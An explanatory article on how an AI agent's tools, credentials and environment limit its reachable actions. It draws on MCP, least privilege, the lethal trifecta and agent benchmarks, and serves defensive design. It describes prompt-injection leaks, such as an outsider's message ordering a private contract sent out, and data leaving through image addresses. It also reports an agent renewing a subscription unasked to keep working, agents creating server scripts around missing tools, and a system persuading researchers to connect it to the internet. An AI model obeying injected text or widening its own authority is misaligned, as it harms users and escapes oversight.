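# How Tool Access Shapes What an AI Agent Can Do

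## What agent tools are and how a tool call works

An AI agent is a software system that works on a task by taking actions, with an AI model choosing each step. In most current agents that model is a large language model, a program trained to predict and produce text. On its own, the model can draft an email but needs a tool to send it. A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can call to read, compute or change something. An agent's tool set is all the tools it has in a given deployment. Ordinary software called the harness passes the model its observations, runs its tool calls and manages its context, which is the text the model works from.

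What an agent achieves or damages depends on the model, the tools, the permissions behind those tools and the setting where they operate. These four factors are easy to confuse because every successful action needs all of them.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to move Thursday's dental appointment to Friday afternoon. The agent has one tool that searches the user's calendar and another that changes the time of an event.

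The harness first sends the model the user's message and a definition of each tool. A definition consists of a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts (here, perhaps, an event identifier and a new start time). According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, the model never receives the code behind a developer's tool, only the schema and, later, the result.

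The model then produces a structured request instead of an answer. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the request's fields: an identifier for the call, the name of the tool, and an object holding the inputs. For the appointment, the request names the search tool and gives "dentist" and Thursday's date as inputs. The model has only written the request at this point, and the calendar search has not yet run.

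Next, the harness reads the request and runs it. It sends the query to the calendar service through the service's API (application programming interface), the channel other programs use to make requests of the service. With the query it sends a credential, which is a password, key or token that gives whoever holds it authority over a system. The service checks the credential and returns the matching event.

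Finally, the harness sends the model the whole conversation with the result appended and matched to the call by the call's identifier. The model now has the event's identifier and can make a second request, perhaps to look for a gap on Friday, and a third to move the event. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or stops for another reason, such as a length limit.

A model can recover from a failed call. If it gets the date format wrong, the harness can return the error message as a result, and the model can correct the input and try again. A person or a rule can also intervene before a call is executed, since the harness can block it. How much control a developer has over this step depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic runs the code for tools such as web search on its own servers, and the model may search, read and search again several times before the developer's application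 receives anything.

How well a model uses a tool also depends on its training. Anthropic publishes standard definitions for a few common tools, including a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands), a file editor, and control of a desktop or browser. Anthropic reports that Claude calls these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, because the company trained the model on thousands of successful runs with exactly these definitions. The guide gives no figures for the difference. If the claim is right, an agent can perform better with one of two equivalent tools partly because the model has practiced with it.

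### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets any compatible agent use the tools a server offers, so developers don't have to write a separate connection for every service. MCP's *Architecture overview* calls the AI application the host. The host creates one client for each server it connects to. The client sends a "tools/list" request and receives the names, descriptions and input schemas of the server's tools. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry for the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends a "tools/call" request with the tool's name and inputs. In the overview's example, a call to a weather tool with the inputs "San Francisco" and "imperial" returns a line of text giving 68°F and light winds.

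The tool set can change while an agent is in use, because a server may add or alter tools and notify its clients. Third parties can also add tools. Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute found an unofficial Google Calendar server on the code-sharing site GitHub dated December 5, 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built calendar tools into their own products. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) uses MCP servers to track the fast-growing population of agent tools. The MCP standard reached its fifth release on July 28, 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts monthly downloads of the MCP development kits above 400 million, though this company figure is weak evidence of how often agents call tools.

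Openness creates a risk because whoever writes a server also writes its tools' descriptions. The Model Context Protocol's rules for tools require clients to treat a tool's annotations (the labels describing how it behaves) as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The rules also recommend, but don't require, that a human always be able to deny a call, so each application decides whether and how to provide this.

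### A tool and the credential behind it

An agent's tools determine which operations it can request, and its credentials determine which of those requests the receiving system will accept. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT accessing a user's Google Drive, which it can do through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser if the user also supplies a login, or through code execution if the user supplies an API token. By the same logic, a token left in a readable file expands what an agent with a shell can do, even though its list of tools hasn't changed.

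Many credentials carry their own limits. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes access tokens with scopes, which are named permissions such as "files:read" and "files:write". Read-only access lets an agent observe a system, and write access lets it change the system. If an agent with only the read scope tries to alter a file, the server should refuse and name the scope required. The client can then request a new token with more scopes, a procedure known as step-up authorization. The client adds the new scopes to those it requested before, so an agent's authority can grow as it works.

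Under the MCP specification, clients should also follow least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the authority its task requires. However, authorization is optional in MCP, and a server that runs on the user's own machine over a direct connection takes its credentials from its environment instead. In practice, the server's access is then limited by whatever credentials someone has put there.

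In joint guidance on agentic AI, the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cyber security agency, and its partners in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand describe a calendar bot that can open everyone's meeting data when it needs only the data of the person asking. The bot's search tool could be identical, word for word, to the one in a well-designed system.

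### The range of tools

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2025 they published two taxonomies of agent tools in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, drawing on a workshop with about 140 experts.

The first taxonomy sorts tools by what they let a model do. Perception tools bring in information from internal databases, internet searches, diagnostic readouts or physical sensors. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, simulations, scratchpads and memory, help the model work with the information it has. Action tools affect the environment directly. They are by far the broadest group and include logins, payment wallets, point-and-click control of an application or a whole desktop, code execution, calendar and social media APIs, phone calls, other agents, and physical equipment such as robotic arms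 and laboratory instruments. Stein's collection includes tools for sending cryptocurrency and steering drones.

A single tool can cover many of these entries. Stein separates narrow tools, which limit the agent to one function or service, from general-purpose tools, which give it access to an unconstrained environment. A function that only transfers a cryptocurrency is narrow, while a browser is general-purpose because an agent with suitable logins can use it to search, send messages, buy things or operate any service that has a web page. The number of tools is therefore a poor measure of access, because an agent with twenty narrow tools may be able to do less than an agent with one shell.

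The second taxonomy combines a tool's permissions with the trustworthiness of the environment in which the agent uses it. NIST gives one kind of agent system for each combination.

| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Retrieval from a chosen collection of documents | Use of one application through its interface or API | Coding agent in a trusted code repository |
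| Untrusted | "Deep research" on the open web | Browser use | Control of a whole computer |

Trust matters because material an agent reads can contain hidden instructions, which the agent may follow as if its user had given them. This is called prompt injection. It is possible because tool results enter the same context as the user's request, and the model cannot reliably tell the two apart.

The joint guidance describes a phishing email whose hidden instructions lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware, and web search can bring in such text just as easily. Anyone who can send the user an invitation can also put text into the calendar that the calendar agent will read, so that agent is less safe than its place in the table's top row, as a constrained writer in a trusted environment, suggests. Read-only access still carries some risk, because a search query goes to an outside server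 and can include private data. This is one reason the MCP rules recommend showing users a tool's inputs before the call is sent.

Workshop participants suggested other ways to sort tools, including by how severe the possible harm is and whether an action is reversible. Neither published taxonomy includes these criteria. A tool that moves a dental appointment and a tool that changes a boiler's target pressure can fall in the same category when tools are sorted only by permission and environment.

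### Tools that reach physical processes

The boiler belongs to operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes. Factories, power grids, waterworks, railways and the heating systems of large buildings depend on it. According to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the pressure in the boiler. A controller compares the measurement with a set point, the value the process is meant to hold, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command.

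The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads its sensors, runs its control logic and commands its actuators in a repeating scan cycle. Cycle times for control loops range from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST. A language model that needs a full round trip for each tool call would struggle to keep up with the fastest loops, so an agent in a plant would more plausibly work one layer above the PLC, changing set points while the PLC runs the control loop.

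That upper layer consists of supervisory systems. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems gather readings from scattered sites, such as pumping stations along a pipeline, and send commands back. Distributed control systems do similar work within a single site, such as a refinery. Operators watch the process and adjust set points through screens called human-machine interfaces. A tool that let an agent adjust set points might be as simple as a function that accepts the name of a control loop and a new value.

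Hazardous plants usually also have a safety instrumented system, a separate system with its own sensors, logic and actuators that brings the process to a safe state when a limit is passed. If the boiler's pressure climbs too high, this system can shut off the fuel whatever the ordinary controller is doing. Traditionally, engineers kept safety systems physically and logically apart from the rest of the plant's controls so that a fault in one could not disable the other. NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate, or even combine them in one device. The plant's design therefore partly determines whether an agent's mistake can spread to the safety system.

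The Purdue model, a widely used scheme for industrial networks, arranges all this equipment in levels. The version below follows guidance on AI in OT that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with partner agencies.

| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
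| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small predictive models that spot anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems, stores of historical data | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT systems | Language models and agents for business processes and data analysis |

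The agencies place language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, and they advise against letting such models make safety decisions in OT. An agent on an office computer is therefore several levels above the nearest valve. It can move that valve only if it has a chain of connections and credentials that reaches it, as is the case in many organisations. In one SCADA layout in NIST's guide, the corporate network has access to every control center, and staff can reach the field sites remotely for troubleshooting. NIST recommends separate accounts for the corporate and OT networks, so that an office password does not also give access to the plant.

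## Theory: how a set of tools bounds an agent's actions

An agent given a network route and a password can gain access to a boiler without any change to its model. Theoretical work on agents therefore separates a model's abilities from the actions its situation allows.

### Ability and situation

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* gives a detailed vocabulary for this separation. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues wrote it at Apollo Research, a London organisation that evaluates AI systems. They call the situation "affordances", meaning the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system's environment offers it. Internet connections and tools are both affordances.

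A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any conceivable affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do with the affordances it has now. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using those affordances to obtain more. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers unaided. If the model has a browser, it can open a calculator page, so the addition is a reachable capability but not a contextual one. Propensity is the system's tendency to do one thing rather than another. A model that could write abuse but usually refuses has the capability without the propensity.

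On this account, a new tool widens the contextual and reachable capabilities but not the absolute ones. In practice the distinction is less clear. Sharkey and colleagues count the text in a system's prompt as part of the system, because a model can learn from it. Documentation for hacking software, for example, may give a system a skill it lacked. The tool definitions a harness sends are also prompt text, so an experiment that adds a tool may change both what the agent can act on and, slightly, its skills.

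An agent can use some affordances to gain others. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which borrows the term, contrasts email access with access to cloud accounts and credential management. Email lets a system communicate with other people, while the latter lets it allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

Stein describes an agent by its autonomy, goal complexity and action space. Autonomy is how far the agent works without further direction, which depends on the system's configuration. Goal complexity is how well the agent can break a large aim into steps and keep track of them, which depends on the model, its context and its memory. The action space is what the agent can do through its tools and permissions. Two copies of a coding agent with the same tools and permissions have the same action space, even if one stops for approval before every command and the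 other works unattended for an hour. In Stein's view, the strength of an agent's tendency to misbehave depends on the model, and its tools determine whether that tendency can become a harmful action.

Autonomy and goal complexity are also two of the four dimensions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use to describe agents in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The other two are generality and efficacy. Efficacy is the agent's power to affect its environment, and they score it from 0 to 5 by combining how much the agent can change with how consequential its environment is. An agent with narrow control over physical equipment scores 3, the same as an agent that has moderate control but must act through people. They write that the same model's profile across the four dimensions "may vary hugely" with its environment and tools.

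Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the scores are rough heuristics. An agent gets a score of 0 in every environment if it can only observe. That score suits an agent reading a sensor display better than one searching the web, because a search query can carry private data out. They also mention a finer measure called empowerment, which runs from 0 to 1 and captures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Empowerment would miss some serious harms, because an action such as emailing the user's bank details to a stranger may change almost nothing the agent later observes.

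Writers in this field do not agree on terminology. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, uses "affordances" for a system's components and design, and "capabilities" for things like executing code or altering an agent's permissions. In computer security, "capability" has an older and quite different meaning, which is discussed below with the confused deputy.

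### Reachable outcomes

A little notation makes the idea exact. Let *s₀* be the state of the world when the agent starts, including files, accounts, equipment and the agent's own context. Let *T* be its tool set and *C* the credentials it holds at the start. A call is available if its tool is in *T* and the receiving system would accept it with the credentials the agent has at that moment. The reachable outcomes are then

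*R*(*s₀*, *T*, *C*) = all states that some finite sequence of available calls can produce from *s₀*.

The agent starts with the credentials in *C* and can gain more through its calls, for example by reading a file that contains a token. The definition covers what the agent could bring about if it made the necessary sequence of calls, whether by skill, by accident or because somebody steered it. It doesn't depend on whether the model would ever find that sequence.

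Adding one tool to *T* gives a larger set, *T′*. Every sequence of calls that worked before still works, since the agent doesn't have to use the new tool. So *R*(*s₀*, *T*, *C*) is contained in *R*(*s₀*, *T′*, *C*), and the set of reachable outcomes grows or stays the same. Extra credentials have the same effect. This reasoning holds as long as adding the tool doesn't disable anything else, as it would if a company revoked one permission whenever it granted another.

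It follows that adding a tool cannot remove a bad outcome from those the agent can reach, which designers can overlook. For example, an agent given a tool for consulting a supervisor can still send a message without asking. To prevent this, someone has to replace the send tool with a narrower one that sends a message only after the supervisor approves it.

Adding tools can also make an agent perform worse. A longer tool list gives the model more descriptions to read and more chances to pick the wrong tool, and controlled comparisons have measured losses of this kind. The reachable outcomes limit what the agent can achieve, but raising that limit doesn't guarantee that the agent gets closer to it.

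The possible sequences of tool calls are too numerous to check by listing them. Ten tools that each accepted only one input would already allow 100,000 (10⁵) sequences of five calls, and real tools allow far more because they accept free text.

### Three tools and one leak

Suppose an assistant has one tool that reads the user's private files, one that reads messages from outside, and one that sends messages. The outcome to prevent is a leak in which an outsider's message tells the agent to hand over a private file and the outsider receives it. Assume that outsiders cannot plant text in the files, that the user's own request contains nothing private, and that information can leave only through the send tool.

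| Tools available | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Files | The agent misreports a file to its own user |
| Messages | An outsider misleads the agent, which has nothing private to give away |
| Send | The agent sends a foolish message |
| Files and messages | The agent opens a file on an outsider's order but cannot pass it on |
| Files and send | The agent sends a file to the wrong person by mistake, with no outsider directing it |
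| Messages and send | An outsider gets the agent to send spam or a fraudulent request in the user's name |
| All three | An outsider orders a private file and receives it |

The leak takes three tool calls. The agent checks for new messages and receives one with a request to forward the user's tenancy contract to an address "for verification". If the injection works, the model calls the file tool to get the contract, and the file service returns it because the credential is valid. The model then calls the send tool to mail the contract, and the mail service also finds a valid credential, so both services have worked correctly by their own rules.

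A reviewer who examined the tools one at a time would have approved all three, and correctly, because no single tool can cause the leak. No pair can cause it either, though some pairs have other faults. A combination of tools can let an agent reach outcomes that it could not reach with only some of those tools.

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. An agent with 10 tools needs 10 individual reviews, but it has 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs and 10 × 9 × 8 / 6 = 120 triples. An eleventh tool adds one individual review, 10 pairs and 45 triples. Most of these combinations will be harmless, but reviewing tools one at a time cannot identify the harmful ones.

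Companies can also split the dangerous combination across several agents, so that it doesn't appear in any single agent's tool list. If one agent reads the files and passes summaries to another that handles the mail, the two together can do what the three-tool assistant does. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines, at the design stage, how permissions held by different agents in an enterprise may combine. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies compositionality (how properties of the parts carry over to the whole) as a central research challenge.

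### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The software developer Simon Willison gave the three-tool pattern its best-known name in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), which warned against any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He listed reports of attacks exploiting this combination in products from most of the large AI companies. He wrote that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. This removes one of the three elements but leaves the model as easy to mislead as before.

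A single tool can supply two or even all three of the ingredients. An email tool provides both private data and untrusted content, because anyone can write to the user. Willison describes a GitHub MCP server that supplied all three. It could read private repositories and public issue reports, which an attacker could file, and it could create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private contents. Even loading an image can send data out, because the agent can put stolen text in the image's web address. A link can carry stolen text in the same way if the user clicks it. A reviewer therefore has to check what data each tool can bring in and send out, whatever the tool's name suggests.

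Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the pattern into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's third ingredient because it also covers deleting or altering records in response to an injected instruction.

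Meta gives the example of an email assistant similar to the one above. Its developer can restrict it to mail from trusted senders, run it without access to real data, or require a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. An agent's configuration can also change partway through a session. For example, it might research a question on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Malicious text from the web may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send data out.

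The rule makes the counting problem manageable. A reviewer answers three yes-or-no questions about each tool, so 10 tools require 30 answers, and can then see whether the whole set has all three properties. The reviewer can detect only one known pattern of failure this way. Meta warns that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. For example, an agent that reads only trusted sensors and can change the boiler's target pressure has B and C but not A. It satisfies the rule but can still choose a dangerous pressure with a single call.

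### Why a shell or browser weakens the rest of the list

Removing a tool shrinks the set of reachable outcomes only if no remaining tool can produce the same result. If the three-tool assistant loses its send tool but has a shell on a computer with an open internet connection, it can write a few lines of code that send the contract to any web server. If it has a browser and the user is logged in to webmail, it can send the message from there. In either case, *R* still includes the leak, even though no tool on the list is described as a way to send anything.

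A general-purpose tool of this kind lets the agent write the tools it lacks. It also lets the agent gain access that nobody meant to give it, for example through a saved key or a browser session still logged in to the user's bank. Meta therefore recommends that a web research agent's browser run in a restrictive sandbox (an isolated environment) with no session data preloaded.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, also warns that a shell with unrestricted outbound network access can bypass higher-level controls. The environment where the commands run then sets the effective limits, through the files the account may open, the network destinations it may contact and the processes it may start. OpenAI notes that a harness doesn't isolate this environment by itself. The guide also recommends short-lived credentials, each restricted to one task, and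 advises against giving agents long-lived keys or passwords. Both measures reduce what an agent with a shell might find.

The argument has two limits. First, how general a tool is depends on where it runs. A shell inside a sealed container, with no network connection and no credentials, can compute almost anything but change very little outside it. Second, a narrow tool can add abilities that a shell lacks. If a payment service keeps its credential on its own server and accepts requests only through its own tool, code on the agent's computer can't reproduce that tool, so removing it stops the agent from making payments. The tool list is a weak limit when the shell can reach the same systems as the tools with the same authority, which is common on an ordinary work computer because the user's own logins are there.

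### Least privilege

The rule of least privilege is one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The original passage, reproduced in Levchenko's lecture slides, *Principles* (2017), applies the rule to every program and every user. In the notation above, following the rule means choosing the smallest *T* and *C* whose reachable outcomes still include the finished job.

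Saltzer and Schroeder gave two main reasons for the principle of least privilege. It limits the damage from an accident or error, and it reduces the number of possible interactions among privileged programs. The second reason is the same as the counting argument, in which cutting an agent from 10 tools to 5 reduces the possible sets of three tools from 120 to 10. Least privilege also shortens investigations of misuse, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

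Two of their other principles apply directly to tool lists. The first is that designers should base access on permission rather than exclusion, so that an agent gets only what someone has granted. A mistake in such a system tends to show up quickly as a refusal, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden actions may go unnoticed in normal use. The second is separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is stronger than a lock that needs one, because no single accident or deception can open it. A send tool that requires both the agent's request and a person's approval works this way.

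Least privilege is harder to apply to a general assistant than to a payroll program, because the assistant's job changes with every request. A tool set that covers everything the user might ask for includes far more tools than any one task needs. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools visible to a model as authority the model holds all the time, and proposes exposing high-risk tools only when the task requires them and the agent has authorization. Even the minimum set of tools for a task can be dangerous. An assistant whose job is to answer strangers' questions from private files needs all three tools from the example, so applying least privilege would not remove any of them.

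### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse authority that it holds for good reasons. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Engineers there let the compiler, a program that translates source code, write to any file in its home directory so that it could record statistics about its own use. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write there.

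Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It used the user's authority to write the user's output and its own to write the statistics, but it could not specify which it was using for a given file. The code that wrote the output had been correct until the engineers added the permission. Hardy's remedy was a capability in the older sense, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and authorizes its holder to use it. The user would have had to supply such a reference for the output file, so a user without one for the billing records could not have made the compiler write to them.

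The assistant in the three-tool example is the same kind of deputy. It acts with its user's credentials, and an outsider without credentials can use them by writing a message. Its position is worse than the compiler's in that it can receive an order in any text it reads, whereas the compiler received a file name in a place meant for file names. Hardy's remedy can be applied to the tools, which can require a specific grant for a specific file. It is harder to apply to the model, which mixes the user's words and the outsider's in one context and then decides which grant to use.

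Confusion about authority can arise without an attacker. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a software subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. If the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, the payment passes both checks. But the renewal is a new contract, and nobody asked the agent to sign one. Credentials usually record only permission to use a system, not authorization for a particular act.

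### What is possible and what is likely

Reachability treats every outcome alike. A coding agent with a shell could delete the project it is working on, but so could a human programmer, and employers manage that risk by hiring carefully and reviewing the work. One could therefore argue that a model's reliability and supervision matter more than its tool list. This argument has force because reachability cannot distinguish a careful model from a careless one when both have the same shell, and because removing tools also prevents useful work. Some product decisions are consistent with this view. In 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, on several subscription plans, which Willison attributes to the company's confidence in it.

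The comparison with an employee weakens when someone is trying to cause the failure, because an average success rate describes ordinary inputs and attackers look for unusual ones. Willison objects for this reason to products that claim to stop 95% of prompt injections. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure could do better. If the agent has no way to send data out, however, it can't leak the data no matter how many attempts are made.

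An agent's reliability is also harder to verify than the absence of a tool. An engineer can verify in an afternoon that an isolated computer has no outbound connection. Sharkey and colleagues note that one successful demonstration proves a system has a dangerous capability, but a claim about its propensities needs tests over a representative sample from an enormous range of settings.

Effective supervision, like limiting tools, restricts what an agent can do alone. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. Requiring approval before the agent sends a message lowers that maximum without removing the send tool. This works only if the approval step is enforced and the person reviews the action before approving it. OpenAI advises against relying on advisory checks alone for effects that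 must never happen automatically, and Meta notes that a user may blindly confirm a warning. Approval also comes too late to prevent some harms. If an agent drafts replies to customers, a person can stop a bad reply, but by then the agent has already read the customers' records.

Removing a tool that a task doesn't need guarantees that the agent can't misuse it, and no measured level of reliability can match that guarantee. When the task requires the tool, as with an assistant that has to answer strangers, the only safeguards left are reliability and supervision, and the outcome may depend mostly on the model's quality.

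A fixed limit can also become less secure as models become more capable. A stronger model with a shell will find more of the possible sequences of actions than a weak one, which will miss most of them. Sharkey and colleagues describe a system that can interact with the world only through a text terminal used by researchers. If it is capable enough, it might persuade them to connect it to the internet. The people who can grant access are part of the agent's environment, so leaving them out underestimates the range of outcomes it can reach. Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing any proposal to expand a system's affordances.

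## Controlled comparisons: the same model with different tools

An agent's tools limit what it can achieve, but a given model may fall well short of that limit. Researchers can measure the shortfall by running the same model on the same tasks with different tool sets. *A Decade in a Day* (2026), a study of interfaces made for agents, observes that research on computer-using agents typically does the reverse, holding the interface fixed and varying the agent.

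Even when the model stays the same, two tool sets usually differ in more than one way. One may lack an operation, which puts some outcomes out of reach, or offer it in a form the model handles badly, which only makes those outcomes less likely. Some of the experiments below separate these two effects better than others.

### Screen control, MCP tools, or both

*MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 201 tasks in ten desktop programs, including the code editor VS Code and the 3D modeling program Blender. In one configuration, the agent took screenshots and sent mouse and keyboard commands. In another, it could only call the tools on each program's MCP server. A third combined the two. The researchers chose open-source programs so that they could check the results inside each program, in the same way for every configuration.

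The agent completed 75.12% of the tasks with both kinds of access, 70.65% with the screen alone and 53.23% with the MCP tools alone. It completed nine more tasks with both than with the screen alone. Seven of the nine were among the 45 hardest tasks, which take a person more than ten steps on the screen. Adding MCP tools did not change the success rate on the easiest tasks.

This pattern makes sense if one tool call can replace a long series of clicks, any of which could go wrong. A tool call also saves time. Each attempt had a five-minute limit, and running out of time caused 19% of the failures with the screen configuration but only 2% with the combined one. A longer limit might have narrowed the gap.

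The "GUI-only" configuration also let the agent run shell commands, so its score probably overstates what clicking and typing alone can achieve. The score for MCP tools probably understates what such tools can achieve. Yan and colleagues attribute 48% of the failures in that configuration to missing tools, so the result largely reflects how little of each program its MCP server covered.

### What a narrow tool set costs

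*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) examined the coverage problem with newer models and more tasks. The tests covered three platforms: ServiceNow, for managing IT services; GitLab, for software development; and ERPNext, for business records such as invoices and sales orders. The researchers work at ServiceNow, the company behind the first platform.

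Four models each attempted 729 tasks with three kinds of access: the tools of an off-the-shelf MCP server for each platform, a browser, and a terminal from which the agent wrote its own requests to the platform's API. Two of the models also ran with a terminal and a browser together. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average cost per task.

| Model | MCP tools | Browser | Terminal | Terminal and browser |
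|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) | 72.0% ($1.94) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) | 81.4% ($2.22) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% ($0.11) | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) | – |

One task was to order an iPad Pro from a company catalog. The agent with MCP tools found the item but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket and failed the task. The browser agent reached the right page but got lost in its nested frames and never completed the order. The terminal agent made several malformed or misdirected requests, but worked around the errors and placed the order. Its run cost roughly a tenth as much as the browser agent's.

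Across the whole test, the choice of tools affected scores far more than the choice among these four models. Replacing one model with another changed the terminal agent's score by at most 6 points and the browser agent's by at most 11. Replacing the MCP tools with a terminal raised every model's score by 35 to 40 points. The browser and terminal differed mainly in cost. Three of the four models did about equally well with either, but the browser agent cost more to run because it had to process long page descriptions and screenshots at each step.

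The MCP server for ServiceNow offered 83 tools, but 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks required operations that none of them supported. Bechard and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the 444 tasks, across all three platforms, that agents could in principle complete with any kind of access. The terminal's lead over the MCP tools fell to between 15 and 22 points. Missing operations seem to account for roughly half of the original gap, although the smaller set also contains a different mix of tasks.

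Much of the remaining gap came from tools that restricted what the agent could enter. A tool for reporting an incident may accept only a handful of fields when the underlying API accepts dozens, and the agent can't complete a task that depends on one of the others. The MCP agent came closest to its rivals on ERPNext, whose server had seven tools. They could create, read or update any type of record, which is further evidence that the number of tools is a poor measure of access.

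A terminal lets an agent store files and run scripts as well as send any request to the platform's API. To isolate the effect of API access, Bechard and colleagues tested one more agent, which had no shell or files and only a single tool for sending any API request. It completed 73.5% of the tasks at $0.15 each with Sonnet 4.6, and 79.2% at $0.25 each with Opus 4.6. Both results match the terminal agent's at a fraction of the cost. On these tasks, the terminal's advantage over the MCP tools therefore came almost entirely from being able to send any API request. Bechard and colleagues expect a terminal to be more useful on larger jobs, because a short script can update dozens of records in one call and a file can hold results too long for the model's context.

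Narrow tools may give a company less control over an agent than they seem to, which weakens one reason for accepting their lower success rate. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent with MCP tools got around a missing tool by creating a "script include", a piece of code that runs on ServiceNow's server with the privileges of the agent's credential. One of its many narrow tools had therefore given it something close to a general-purpose tool. Bechard and colleagues conclude that it is better to limit the credential than the list of commands. They also note that this kind of workaround is harder to audit than the plain API request it replaces.

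### The same page in three forms

Many programs have no API, or an incomplete one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes screen control as a way to reach old and proprietary software without building a connection to each program, though the agent loses the structure an API provides. Giving the agent a text description of what is on the screen can restore some of that structure.

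Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, measured what this is worth on 2,910 short web tasks, such as choosing a date, moving a slider or filtering a table. People needed an average of 2.7 steps. Each model worked on the same pages under three conditions:

- **Page structure:** the agent received a screenshot and the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements, and acted by naming an element.
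- **Numbered labels:** the agent received a screenshot with a number drawn over each element it could use, and acted by giving the number.
- **Pixels:** the agent received only the screenshot and had to supply the coordinates of each click.

| Model | Page structure | Numbered labels | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 54.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 73.5% | 63.3% |
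| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 74.7% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.8% |

GPT-5 mini's average success rate was 83.1% with the page structure and 48.9% with only pixels, a loss of 34 points. The loss would be worse in a longer job. If a job needed five such interactions and each succeeded independently at these rates, GPT-5 mini would finish about 40% of the time with the page structure and 3% with only pixels. Real interactions aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

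The choice of interface can also change which model scores higher. GPT-5 mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 with the page structure and 35 points lower with pixels. GPT-5.4 did better with pixels than with structure overall, but not on moderately cluttered pages. It scored 86.1% with pixels and 81.6% with structure on uncluttered pages, compared with 72.6% and 82.3% on moderately cluttered ones.

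These conditions change both what the agent sees and how it acts, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of reading a page outline from the benefit of not having to aim a click. Guan and colleagues also ran the OpenAI models through a general chat interface instead of OpenAI's own computer-use tools, and they warn that the results may understate what the models can do in their native setup. Their warning is consistent with Anthropic's report that Claude calls tools more reliably when it has been trained on their exact definitions.

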